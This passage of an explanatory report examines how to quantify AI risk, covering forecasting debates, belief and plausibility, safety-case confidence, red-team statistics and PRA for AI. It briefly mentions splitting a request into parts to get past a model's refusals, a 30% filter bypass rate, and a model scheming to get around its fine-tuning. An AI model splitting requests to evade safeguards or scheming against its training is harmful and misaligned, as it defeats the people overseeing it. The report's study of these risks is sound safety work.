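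Carpenter and colleagues reproduce one of the scenarios, in which a car bomb explodes at a named street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday in September 2023. The bomb contains 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium-137, which the wind carries about 10 kilometres to the north-east. Insurers had to estimate their losses from property damage, interrupted business and injured workers, although no such attack had ever happened anywhere.

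So a government can make companies put figures on an unprecedented event every year. But the Atlanta exercise covers only the size of the loss, not its probability, which is the more disputed half of what dark speculation requires. Insurers also start with far better information than an underwriter of AI risk would. The U.S. Treasury's *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program 2026 Data Call* (2026) is the form on which larger insurers report how much property and payroll they cover in each major city and which ZIP codes have the largest concentrations. An insurer can therefore look up what it covers under the radioactive cloud. Nobody has a comparable inventory of what a stolen AI model could damage.

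The Treasury analyses the answers for a regular report to Congress, most recently the Federal Insurance Office's *Report on the Effectiveness of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Program* (2026). This shows that the exercise is practicable, but only an attack could test whether the insurers' loss estimates are accurate.

### Are such probabilities good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only a few ways, and that none of them works for human extinction caused by AI.

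One way is to use past cases. A car insurer can look at accidents among similar drivers, but there is no set of similar events for AI extinction. Another is to use a theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technological progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of those. (The asteroid case shows that lack of precedent alone isn't fatal, if people agree on the mechanism.)

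That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a months-long tournament in 2022 where participants tried to persuade one another. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting events. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

A track record would be little help in deciding whom to trust about rare risks, because a habit of exaggerating them is practically undetectable. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with a thought experiment. One forecaster knows the true probability of every event. The other also knows it but never gives a figure below 1%, and so overstates a one in a million risk by a factor of 10,000. Under a standard scoring rule, the better forecaster would need about a hundred million forecasts to have a 95%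 chance of scoring higher. The underwriters in dark speculation would have the same problem, since their stories are mostly about rare events.

The best reason to use rough numbers is that a decision often doesn't need a precise one. Suppose the fictional developer could halve the risk of an attack through a shared supplier for $10,000 a year. With $2 billion at stake, this is worth the money if the yearly probability of an attack is above one in 100,000. If experts' estimates range from one in 50,000 to one in 1,000, they differ by a factor of 50, but all of them justify the spending. If one expert instead estimates one in a million, the estimates no longer all support the same decision, but the developer at least knows which disagreement to investigate.

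Researchers also have a large body of evidence on numerical forecasts in geopolitics, where outcomes arrive soon enough to score them. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017) used 888,328 forecasts to study how much precision improves predictions. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that trained forecasters do well in this field, but doubt that the skill carries over to predicting extinction, for which there is little useful evidence.

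A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay objected that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restricting AI is unnecessary either. The objection has some force, because they do claim that restrictions are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk. Their answer to this kind of objection is that those who want to limit other people's freedom must justify their numbers, which is a political principle that better statistics can't settle.

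The two sides disagree less about a developer's own decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor say forecasts may help companies, and they object only to using them in public policy. The fictional developer's estimate of one in a thousand also differs in kind from an estimate of extinction risk, because break-ins are common enough for there to be statistics on them. The developer can reasonably use its figure to compare safeguards. The bottom row of its table is much weaker, and the developer shouldn't rely on it to show that the release meets a fixed limit on risk.

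### Belief and Plausibility

Part of the trouble may be that a single probability mixes up two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) separates them with the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, and are asked what to expect from the next roll.

Only one side certainly has a star, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls the Belief, is 1/6. Two sides certainly have none, so the evidence against is 2/6. Subtracting that from 1 gives the Plausibility, 4/6. The gap of 3/6 between Belief and Plausibility is ignorance, and it corresponds to the three unseen sides. Someone who has to name a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star, but that assumes the hidden sides are like the visible ones.

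Lohn writes such an assessment as a triplet that adds up to 1: certainty that the event will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N) and ignorance (I). For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and he calculates the probability as C/(C + N).

The fictional developer put the probability that its model can guide an amateur through a break-in at 0.5. Suppose it now asks its experts how strong the evidence is on each side. They give 0.2 to the red team's working code, which counts in favour, and 0.2 to the volunteer trial, which counts against. The triplet is [0.2, 0.2, 0.6], so the Belief is 0.2, the Plausibility is 0.8 and the probability is still 0.5.

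After a year of trials, the developer might know that the model can guide about half of amateurs and fails with the rest. The triplet could then be [0.45, 0.45, 0.1], which also gives 0.5. In the first case, the developer should probably run more tests before releasing the model. In the second, more tests would change little, so the developer should spend the money on safeguards.

The triplets can also show what people disagree about. Lohn takes two groups from an earlier study, a sceptical one that put the probability of an AI catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned one that put it at 0.25. Both could have the same Belief, since the sceptics' triplet might be [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998]. They would then agree on the case for catastrophe and disagree about the case against it. Nobody asked the two groups the extra question, so this is only a possibility,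 and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs did differ.

Combining experts is less tidy. Imagine that one expert is 15% certain of a catastrophe and another is 20% certain. The result depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean:

| Meaning of the remainder | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 0.32 | 1 |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 0.042 | 0.042 |
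| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 0.03 | 0.32 |

If each expert's remaining weight represents ignorance, the experts never contradict each other, and the Belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.32. If the remaining weight is instead assigned to no catastrophe, they agree on catastrophe with a weight of 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03, agree on no catastrophe with a weight of 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68, and contradict each other with the remaining 0.29. Yager's rule counts this 0.29 as ignorance. Dempster's rule removes it and scales up the other weights to sum to 1, which raises the weight on catastrophe from 0.03 to 0.03/0.71, or about 0.042.

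Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. When two experts have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which works more like an average. In one of his examples, the experts' Beliefs are 0.045 and 0.06, and both experts express a lot of ignorance. Dempster's rule gives 0.078, which is higher than either expert's Belief, while pooling gives 0.052.

Lohn concedes that the variety of rules is an important shortcoming, and that Belief and Plausibility may be no more accurate than probability because experts still have to supply the numbers. He argues that they communicate risk better because they express "I don't know" as a quantity that decision-makers can see. But almost any poorly understood danger gets a high Plausibility, so Plausibility alone is a bad guide to priorities. Lohn recommends continuing to ask for the probability, and also asking how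 strong the evidence is for and against.

### Attaching questions to scenarios

Another way to turn scenarios into probabilities is to forecast a scenario's early signs instead of the catastrophe at its end. *A Better Crystal Ball* (2020), by Scoblic and the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, proposed combining scenario planning with probabilistic forecasting. *The Only Winning Move* (2020), Mechanical Dolphin's interview with Scoblic, describes the link as "question clusters", groups of testable hypotheses that planners derive from each scenario. Slides from the Treasurers Roundtable's *Strategic Foresight* (2021) call the questions "signposts" towards one future or another. Each question has to be precise enough for its answer to be indisputable, such as "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" rather than "Will I fall in love?"

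The cluster for the fictional developer's second scenario, the rival's downloadable model, might include questions such as whether such a model will solve 60% of the hacking exercises by June and whether the rival will release its next model for download by September. Forecasters give each question a probability, and within months anyone can check their accuracy. This avoids much of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection, since they accept forecasts of AI milestones.

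A good question also has to distinguish between futures. Say the developer gives the scenario a probability of 0.2, and thinks the June result has a 0.9 chance of occurring if the scenario is coming true and a 0.3 chance if it isn't. If the result occurs, the scenario's probability rises to (0.2 × 0.9)/(0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3), or about 0.43. If the second chance were 0.85 instead of 0.3, the probability would rise only to about 0.21. Many facts about AI progress are similarly uninformative, because people who expect a catastrophe and people who don't both predict them.

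RAND, a research organisation, and Metaculus, a forecasting platform, have since developed the idea into a five-step method for project managers, subject experts, forecasters and the people who will use the results. Those using the method concentrate on factors that are both important and uncertain, because forecasts are most useful there. *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* applies the method to how AI will change now that companies sell agents (programs that carry out tasks by themselves) as desktop products.

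A scenario that includes numbers from the start can later be checked against events. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in 2025, describes with dates and figures how AI could progress from ordinary assistants to systems far more capable than people. In 2026 its authors graded the early predictions and concluded that measurable progress had been slower than in the story. For example, if a story has a test score rising from 20% to 60% in a year and the real score rises to 50%, progress on that measure was three quarters as fast as in the story.

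Grading of this kind can show whether the early steps of a story are happening faster or slower than predicted, which gives the authors a reason to revise their dates. When authors grade their own story, an unfavorable result is more credible than a favorable one. But they also choose which sentences count as predictions and how to score the vague ones, so it would be better to fix the rules in advance and have somebody else apply them. Since a story follows a single path, the grade measures how closely that path matched events, not how accurate the authors' probabilities were. Even a perfect grade for the first year would be weak evidence about the ending, because stories with very different endings can share the same first year.

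## The arithmetic of combining test results, risk estimates and safety arguments

The fictional developer now has red-team results, a risk estimate, a safety argument and a set of scenarios, and its managers want to know what these show together. A few short calculations give part of the answer. They show how much a run of failed attacks proves, how quickly doubt builds up in a long argument, and when another test is worth paying for. The developer's numbers are again invented, and every calculation relies on assumptions that may be wrong.

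### What a run of failed attacks proves

The red team spent 60 hours trying to get the model to produce ransomware and failed. Suppose they made 300 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance p of success and none affected another, the chance that all 300 would fail is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. If p were 1%, all 300 would fail about 5% of the time, and if p were higher, this would happen less often. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate. After n failures and no successes, the bound is roughly 3/n, a shortcut they call the rule of three.

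The 95% means that if the true rate were above 1%, the testers would have seen a success at least 95% of the time. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%, because that probability also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before the test.

Limiting attackers to a 1% success rate gives little protection if they can keep trying. The chance of at least one success is 63% in 100 attempts and above 99.99% in 1,000. To support the claim that there is a 95% chance that 10,000 real attempts would all fail, testers would need about 584,000 failed attempts in a row. At five attempts an hour, that would take more than 13 years of continuous testing.

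A program could make that many attempts in much less time, but most would be variations on one another, and the rule of three requires independent attempts. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 ideas, each worded ten ways, and all the wordings of an idea succeed or fail together. The developer then has 30 independent results, and the bound is about 10%.

The red team's attempts must also resemble what criminals will do. If the team had sent 300 complete requests and never thought of splitting one into parts, it could have reported an upper bound of 1% on the success rate, even though splitting worked against the same model in seven of ten tries.

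Criminals also learn from each refusal, and once one of them posts a working trick on a forum, the success rate may jump from 1% to 70% overnight. The rule of three doesn't account for this because it assumes a fixed rate. So 1% is the lowest upper bound that 300 failed attempts can support, and the developer should usually assume a higher rate.

### How doubt builds up in a chain of claims

Suppose the developer's safety case has ten claims, all of which must be true for the conclusion to follow, and the developer is 99% confident in each. If the claims are independent, its confidence that all ten are true is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. At 95% confidence in each, it would be about 60%.

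Independence matters less here than it did for the failed attacks. With 99% confidence in each of the ten claims, the confidence that all of them are true ranges from 90%, if no two are ever false together, to 99%, if they are always false together. Justifying 99% confidence in even one claim about an AI system is harder than combining the claims.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby introduced in *Assurance 2.0* (2020). Assessors start with a positive case, in which evidence supports the top claim through logically valid steps. Each step has a "side-claim" stating the conditions under which it holds. The assessors then search for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might be wrong. They must refute each one, change the system or the argument, or accept what remains as a residual doubt.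 Finally, they decide whether the residual doubts are small enough for the system to go into use. They calculate a numerical confidence only for an argument that has already passed the logical check.

Barrett and colleagues applied the method to the template for a cyber safety case whose logic Feakins and colleagues criticised. The template makes an "inability" argument, which is that the model isn't capable of causing the harm. Nobody can test a model's ability to carry out kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so for those the template relies on noticing them after release. The team expanded this part into a claim that the developer can detect a new kind of attack and take the model offline within seven days. They chose these numbers for illustration:

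| Claim | Confidence, given the evidence | Confidence in the side-claim | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring detects all new kinds of attack within one day | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.48 |
| Staff revise the safety case within five days | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| The developer takes the model offline within one day | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.56 |

The remaining side-claim, that each step follows the one before without delay, has a confidence of 0.8. Multiplying all the confidences gives 0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 × 0.8, or about 0.17. A more cautious rule adds up the doubts, which total 1.5. Because this is more than 1, the confidence under that rule is zero.

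They also calculated that assessors would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven-day claim's seven elements to reach 95% confidence in the whole claim. This claim is a small part of a full safety case, for which 95% might still be too low.

The numbers were hard to estimate because they depend on forecasts for which there is little data. The claim about taking the model offline, for example, requires predicting whether executives would switch off a product that earns money. The team had no human experts available, so they assigned roles such as economist or policy analyst to 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated OpenAI model, and had them revise their estimates over up to five rounds. On 100 questions about events after the model's training data ended, the panel was better calibrated than forecasters on Metaculus, meaning its probabilities more closely matched how often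 the events happened.

The panel then estimated how likely each of the template's eight defeaters was to hold. It put seven between 62% and 73%, and the eighth, that a model would scheme to get around its fine-tuning, at 19%. The estimates barely changed when the team repeated the exercise, which Barrett and colleagues count as an advantage. But this reproducibility is weak evidence of accuracy, because the panel's fifty members are copies of one model and share its errors. The model's performance on questions about world events is also an uncertain guide to how well it judges arguments about cyberattacks.

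Barrett and colleagues also ran into a circular problem with Assurance 2.0, which requires assessors to estimate the risk from a residual doubt before they accept it. One such doubt is that monitoring might miss a new kind of attack, but assessors can't estimate the risk of an attack that nobody has thought of.

Still, the exercise improved the argument, because writing out the side-claims showed where it was weak. For example, a successful drill of the emergency shutdown is good evidence only if staff would behave the same way under commercial pressure. The numbers were also useful for comparisons. Refuting the main doubt about monitoring might raise the 0.6 in the table to 0.85, which would raise the total from 0.17 to 0.25. Refuting the doubt about the shutdown might raise the 0.8 to 0.9, which would raise the total only to 0.20. So monitoring deserves attention first, even if nobody believes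 the 0.17. Barrett and colleagues conclude that this kind of comparison is the best use of the numbers.

They also suggest that future work could put a probability inside the claim. *Assurance 2.0* explains that confidence in such a claim then reflects uncertainty about the stated quantity. The fictional developer could claim that the chance of a week-long shutdown in the first year is below one in 500, instead of claiming that its release doesn't noticeably raise the number of break-ins. The estimate from its event tree, one in 1,000, would then become part of the argument, and the developer would have a weaker claim to defend. This seems the most natural way to join a risk assessment to a safety case.

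### Why the claims are there

Multiplying confidences means that every claim the developer adds lowers the total, so a thorough argument scores worse than a sketchy one. Bloomfield and Rushby, who invented Assurance 2.0, no longer recommend multiplying confidences or adding doubts for general use (*Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, 2025). They want assessors to ask why a step has several claims and to choose the calculation accordingly.

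Sometimes each claim covers a different hazard. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard, 30% from another and 10% from everything else, and confidence in the three claims is 90%, 95% and 80%. They take the weighted average, 90.5%.

In other arguments, two claims support the same conclusion with different kinds of evidence. To show that a program contains no unreachable code, engineers might both test it and run static analysis, which examines the code without executing it. If testing leaves a doubt of 5% and static analysis a doubt of 10%, and the two fail independently, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%. Adding static analysis to testing therefore raises confidence from 95% to 99.5%.

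The old rules still suit steps where everything has to go right. Bloomfield and Rushby discuss the seven-day claim as an example.

They multiply the result by confidence in the side-claim, which can give strange answers. If the engineers are only 90% sure that testing and static analysis are different enough, the 99.5% falls to about 89.5%. That is lower than the 95% from testing alone, so adding the static analysis appears to reduce confidence. But even if the two methods overlapped completely, testing would still give 95% confidence in the conclusion. Allowing for this gives 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

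### The case against quantified confidence

Two NASA researchers, Graydon and Holloway (2016), examined whether any of these calculations deserve trust. *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* reviewed twelve techniques. Five used Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of events and their dependencies with a conditional probability attached to each event. Six used the theory behind Lohn's Belief and Plausibility, or related theories, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, then changed them slightly to look for implausible results. They found such results for nine of the twelve techniques. For two others, the inventors had published no reproducible example, and the last technique's example wasn't suited to this test.

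A common failure was that a technique could hide missing evidence or evidence against safety. Suppose the fictional developer is 99% confident that it has dealt with nine of its ten hazards and has no evidence about the tenth. A simple average that counts the tenth as zero gives 89%, which looks high even though the tenth hazard might be the attack through a shared supplier. Another failure was that results depended on how analysts divided the hazards, which is often arbitrary.

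Graydon and Holloway also found little evidence in favour of the techniques. Inventors usually presented one example with a plausible answer. Only two techniques had any empirical support. In one experiment, 31 master's students judged arguments on a five-point scale, and the technique's answers typically differed from theirs by about one point, roughly as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. But the experimenters had used the same data to set up the technique and to test it. In a survey about the other technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would make assessments more accurate and eight were neutral. None of them had seen it tested, so the survey is evidence only of what they expected.

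Bloomfield and Rushby reply that their new method isn't vulnerable to the counterexamples. Assessors must check the logic first, so a case with no evidence about one hazard should fail before anyone calculates confidence in it. This answers the complaint about implausible results, but it doesn't meet Graydon and Holloway's demand for controlled experiments or historical studies. The application by Barrett and colleagues doesn't meet that demand either, because it is another worked example.

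Describing risk in words can mislead people as well. Bloomfield and Rushby recall that people understood the phrase "fair chance" differently before the Bay of Pigs invasion, which contributed to a major strategic failure. For balance, they also cite the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where engineers had serious worries about how the seals would perform in the cold, but managers relied on numerical estimates that were far too optimistic.

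### When the analysis itself is wrong

A 10% doubt about a safety case doesn't mean a 10% chance of harm, because a system can be safe even if the argument for its safety is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to connect the two. They point out that a risk estimate is really the probability of harm if the analysis behind it is sound. The overall probability also has to include the case where it isn't:

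P(harm) = P(sound) × p + P(flawed) × q

Here p is the reported estimate and q is the probability of harm if the analysis is flawed. Say the developer calculates a one in a million chance that its model will bring down a country's payment system in the first year. If there is a 1% chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and a one in a thousand chance of the disaster if it does, the result is

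0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 1.1 in 100,000. This is 11 times the reported figure, and more than nine tenths of it comes from the possible flaw. If the chance of a flaw is 10%, which is the doubt left by the ten-claim safety case, the risk is about one in 10,000.

The correction matters mainly for very small probabilities. The developer's estimate for a week-long shutdown was one in 1,000. With a 1% chance of a flaw and a q of one in 100, the correction would raise that estimate by only 9%.

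A 1% chance of a flaw isn't especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of medical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly in rounding and copying. These figures are old and come from other fields, but there is no obvious reason to expect AI risk assessments to be more reliable.

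Ord and colleagues divide flaws into three kinds, those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin's theory was incomplete when he estimated the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years, because nobody yet knew about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test understood the theory, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 to a calculation error, because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. For the fictional developer, the equivalents might be a wrong idea of how models acquire skills, an event tree that omits theft of the model, and a misplaced decimal point.

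Their main test case is the safety of particle colliders. One influential analysis put the chance that a collider in New York State would produce a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the reported risk. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw. The argument relied on the survival of the Earth and other bodies, but people can only observe a universe in which their own planet has survived. The corrected estimate was even lower, below one in a trillion, so this flaw had not hidden any danger and is an example of how q can be small.

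When a reported probability is extremely small, its exact value hardly matters. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the physics is so much larger that the figure means little more than that we know of no way for this to happen.

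Ord and colleagues acknowledge that, in general, a flaw could mean the risk is lower than reported. But when the reported probability is one in a million, the true probability can be at most one in a million lower, while it could be much higher.

The more serious weakness is that nobody knows q. The risk of a payment collapse stays close to one in a million if the developer puts q at one in 100,000, but rises to about one in 1,000 if it puts q at one in ten. The formula can't determine which value is right. It is useful in practice because it shows that a more precise p would be useless, and that the developer should look for errors or find a separate reason to think the disaster unlikely.

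If a second analysis also has a 1% chance of a flaw, independently of the first, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, and the risk falls from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. Ord and colleagues praise a safety study of the Large Hadron Collider for using this approach. Its first argument was that any black holes would quickly evaporate. Its second was that any that didn't would keep their electric charge, so the collider's black holes could be dangerous only if those that cosmic rays make in nature were dangerous too. If both arguments were wrong, the long lives of certain stars still ruled out a rapid disaster. Ord and colleagues also recommend splitting the assessors into a team that estimates the risk and a team of devil's advocates, which amounts to red teaming the analysis.

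The benefit depends on the analyses having different flaws. If half of the flaws in one analysis are also in the other, so both are flawed 0.5% of the time, the risk is about 6 in a million.

### Methods that miss the same hazards

The same problem affects the search for hazards. Suppose the developer's risk assessment and its red team each miss 20% of the serious hazards. If their misses are independent, they both miss a hazard 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of the time. If the misses are correlated, the figure is 0.04 + correlation × 0.2 × 0.8:

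| Correlation between misses | Hazards that both methods miss | Share of the first method's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the developer misses three times as many hazards as it would with independent methods. That correlation is plausible if the same few experts guided both methods.

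More methods of the same kind may not help much. A correlation of 0.5 could arise if one hazard in nine, such as the theft of the developer's own model, were invisible to everyone involved and each method independently missed a tenth of the rest. Adding a safety case and a scenario exercise with the same blind spot would then reduce the share of missed hazards only from 12% to 11.1%. Four fully independent methods that each missed 20% of hazards would together miss only 0.16%. The developer would therefore gain more from one assessor with a different background than from two more documents by the same people.

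Bloomfield and Rushby show how much confidence in a conclusion can depend on the relationship between its supporting claims. If an assessor is 49% confident in each of two claims, treating them as independent gives 74% confidence in the conclusion. The true figure could be anywhere from 49%, if the second claim adds nothing, to 98%, if the two cover entirely different concerns. When nobody knows how the claims are related, they suggest calculating the alternatives.

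Dependence can also go unnoticed in a single risk estimate. Touzet and colleagues observe that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to leave out how the probabilities of different events depend on one another. In the fictional developer's fault tree, monitoring fails one time in five, whoever the criminals are. But criminals skilled enough to get into a network are probably also better at avoiding detection. If monitoring fails against half of them, the chance of a shutdown is 0.0025 instead of 0.001.

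A related calculation shows how much a second test adds to a safety case. Barrett and colleagues explain that new evidence raises confidence most when it would be surprising given the earlier evidence alone, but expected if the claim is true. Suppose that after the volunteer trial, the developer is 80% confident that its model gives amateurs no useful help. It then runs a second test that a harmless model would pass 95% of the time. If this test is quite different from the trial, a harmful model that had passed the trial might pass it 30% of the time. A pass then raises confidence to (0.8 × 0.95)/(0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3), or 93%. If the test is almost a repeat of the trial, and such a model would pass it 90% of the time, a pass raises confidence only to 81%.

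The developer can estimate how much its methods overlap by planting known weaknesses in a copy of the system and recording which teams find each one. The estimate will probably be too optimistic about hazards nobody has imagined, because somebody has to think of a weakness to plant it.

### What a second method is worth

Testing costs money and delays the release, so the developer needs to know when to stop. Suppose the release is worth $10 million, the harm would cost $1 billion, and the developer estimates the probability of harm at 0.5%. The expected loss is $5 million, so releasing the model is worth a net $5 million.

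The 0.5% is an average over two possibilities. There is a 10% chance that the model has a hazard the risk assessment missed, in which case the probability of harm is 4%. Otherwise it is about 0.11%. A perfect test would show which is true. If the hazard is there, the expected loss from a release is $40 million, so the developer would withhold the model and gain nothing. If it isn't, the release is worth about $8.9 million. The expected value with the test is therefore 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 8.9, or about $8 million. That is $3 million more than without the test, so the developer should pay at most $3 million for it.

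Real tests miss things, and the value falls in proportion. The catch rates here come from the table of correlated misses:

| Second method | Chance that it catches the hazard | Most it is worth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | $3 million |
| Misses independent of the first method's | 80% | $2.4 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 40% | $1.2 million |
| Same blind spots | 0% | Nothing |

False alarms reduce a test's value further. If a test catches every hazard but also flags one safe model in five, the developer loses some good releases and the test is worth $1.4 million.

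A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. If the worst possible result were a 0.9% probability of harm, the expected loss would be $9 million and the developer would still release the model, so it would have no reason to pay for the test. The calculation leaves out the developer's option to fix a hazard the test finds, which would make the test more valuable. It also multiplies probability by damage, which Kaplan and Garrick warned can hide a ruinous loss.

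Barrett and colleagues offer a rougher way to decide which doubts about a safety case to investigate first. For doubts that don't threaten the logic of the argument, they add the probability that the doubt is justified to the gain in confidence from refuting it, then divide by the effort required. In their example, the doubt about monitoring gets a score of (0.75 + 0.08)/0.6 = 1.38, and the doubt about the shutdown gets (0.65 + 0.03)/0.8 = 0.85. Each probability is more than nine times the gain in confidence, so the probabilities largely determine the result unless assessors adjust the weights, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge. The score also doesn't include whether resolving a doubt would change the decision, so a probable and easily checked doubt could come first even if the developer would release the model either way.

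The result also depends on who bears the loss. If the developer would pay only a tenth of the $1 billion, and its customers and their clients would pay the rest, its own expected loss after the worst test result is $4 million, so it would still expect to gain $6 million from the release. The perfect test is then worth nothing to the developer, although it is worth $3 million when everyone's losses count.

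## AI risk assessments built from several methods

The fictional developer's calculations started from ready-made numbers, such as a one-in-five chance that monitoring fails. In a real assessment, most of the work is getting such numbers from test scores, red-team reports and expert opinion. Four published procedures show how people might do this. Two produce risk estimates, one produces a safety argument, and one lists attacks, both foreseen and unforeseen by a system's designers.

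### PRA for AI

Wisakanto and colleagues designed PRA for AI to combine findings from benchmarks, red teams, audits and safety cases in one risk assessment. Assessors fill in a spreadsheet workbook with templates and reference tables. They start from the AI system's features, because people who start from known dangers tend to return to those already widely discussed.

The features, or "aspects", fall into four kinds. Capabilities are things the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is the information the system has about a field, such as biochemistry. Affordances are what its surroundings let it do, such as using the internet without restrictions. Impact domains are the parts of the world that could be harmed, such as infrastructure or people's health. The workbook divides these into narrower groups, down to individual hazards. The hazards it lists are only examples, and assessors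 must add their own.

For each aspect, assessors hold the others fixed and ask what harm would become possible if that one reached its highest plausible level. They consider harms from the model's competence and from its incompetence. The fictional developer's table lists only harms of competence, where the model is good at something nobody wants it to do. It omits harms of incompetence, such as a security team taking down its own network by installing a faulty fix the model wrote.

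Assessors then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards from the system and backwards from the damage, using a list of "propagation operators" as a reminder of how risks spread and grow. In one of the paper's examples, a medical AI system makes slightly biased diagnoses. The errors accumulate, other hospitals start using similar models, and doctors adapt their practice to them, until one group of patients gets worse care everywhere.

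Each pathway gets a harm severity level (HSL) and a likelihood level (LL). Severity has several scales, including these two:

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HSL-1, marginal but non-trivial | 1 or more | $10 million or more |
| HSL-2, tragic | 20 or more | $200 million or more |
| HSL-3, severe | 700 or more | $7 billion or more |
| HSL-4, devastating | 40,000 or more | $40 billion or more |
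| HSL-5, extreme | 3.5 million or more | $35 trillion or more |
| HSL-6, globally catastrophic | 500 million or more | $400 trillion or more |

LL-8 covers probabilities from one in ten up to certainty. Each level below it covers probabilities ten times lower, down to LL-1, which covers one in 100 million to one in 10 million. LL-0 is for events that are impossible or rarer than one in a trillion. A fixed matrix converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9.

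The scales are conventions with some minor flaws. The thresholds for deaths come from multiplying successive Fibonacci numbers. Most of the lower levels equate one death with $10 million of damage, but HSL-4 equates it with $1 million. A probability of one in a billion has no level. On a separate scale for job losses, HSL-5 starts at 15,000 people and HSL-4 at 12 million, which must be a mistake.

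The fictional developer's risk table shows how the conversion loses information. The theft of customer records, at $2 million, is too small to count as HSL-1. The shutdown of one company is HSL-1, and the attack through a shared supplier is HSL-2. Both probabilities are exactly on the borders between bands. If the developer chooses the higher band each time, both events are rated risk level 3, even though the expected loss from the supplier attack is four times that from the shutdown.

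The final report card shows the highest risk level that any scenario reached for each group of aspects, so that averaging doesn't hide a serious pathway. When a team does the assessment, members first make separate estimates, then compare their reasons where their estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate they still find justified after the discussion.

Under this rule, ten scenarios at level 5 give the same result as one, and an extra scenario can raise the result but never lower it, so a thorough assessment may make a system look more dangerous than a hasty one would. The workbook also counts the scenarios at each level and records how deep the assessment went, which helps with comparisons. The highest estimate also tends to be too high. If each of five assessors has an independent 20% chance of overestimating by a level, at least one will do so 67% of the time, and the result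 will be too high unless the discussion corrects it. This bias may be acceptable if it helps avoid missing a catastrophe, but it makes the levels unsuitable for calculating expected losses.

### A 30% bypass rate as evidence

In PRA for AI, a red-team finding is evidence about one step of a pathway. In Wisakanto and colleagues' example, the step is getting around the system's safety guidelines, and a red team has bypassed one safety filter in 30% of its attempts. The assessor considers the test conditions, comparable cases, the rest of the system and how closely the attempts resemble the step. They then record the 30% as partial evidence for their own estimate of the step's probability, rather than using 0.3 as the estimate. Finally, they combine their estimate with those for the other steps.

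Suppose the other steps together have a probability of 0.02. If an attempt has a 0.3 probability of getting past the filter, the pathway has a probability of 0.006, which is LL-6. If real criminals would each make three independent attempts, at least one would succeed 66% of the time, and the pathway's probability would rise to 0.013, which is LL-7. The assessor's view of how criminals differ from testers can change the result by one level, and the procedure has no formula for estimating that difference. The bands are broad enough to absorb smaller errors, since any probability of getting past the filter between 0.05 and 0.5 would leave the pathway in LL-6.

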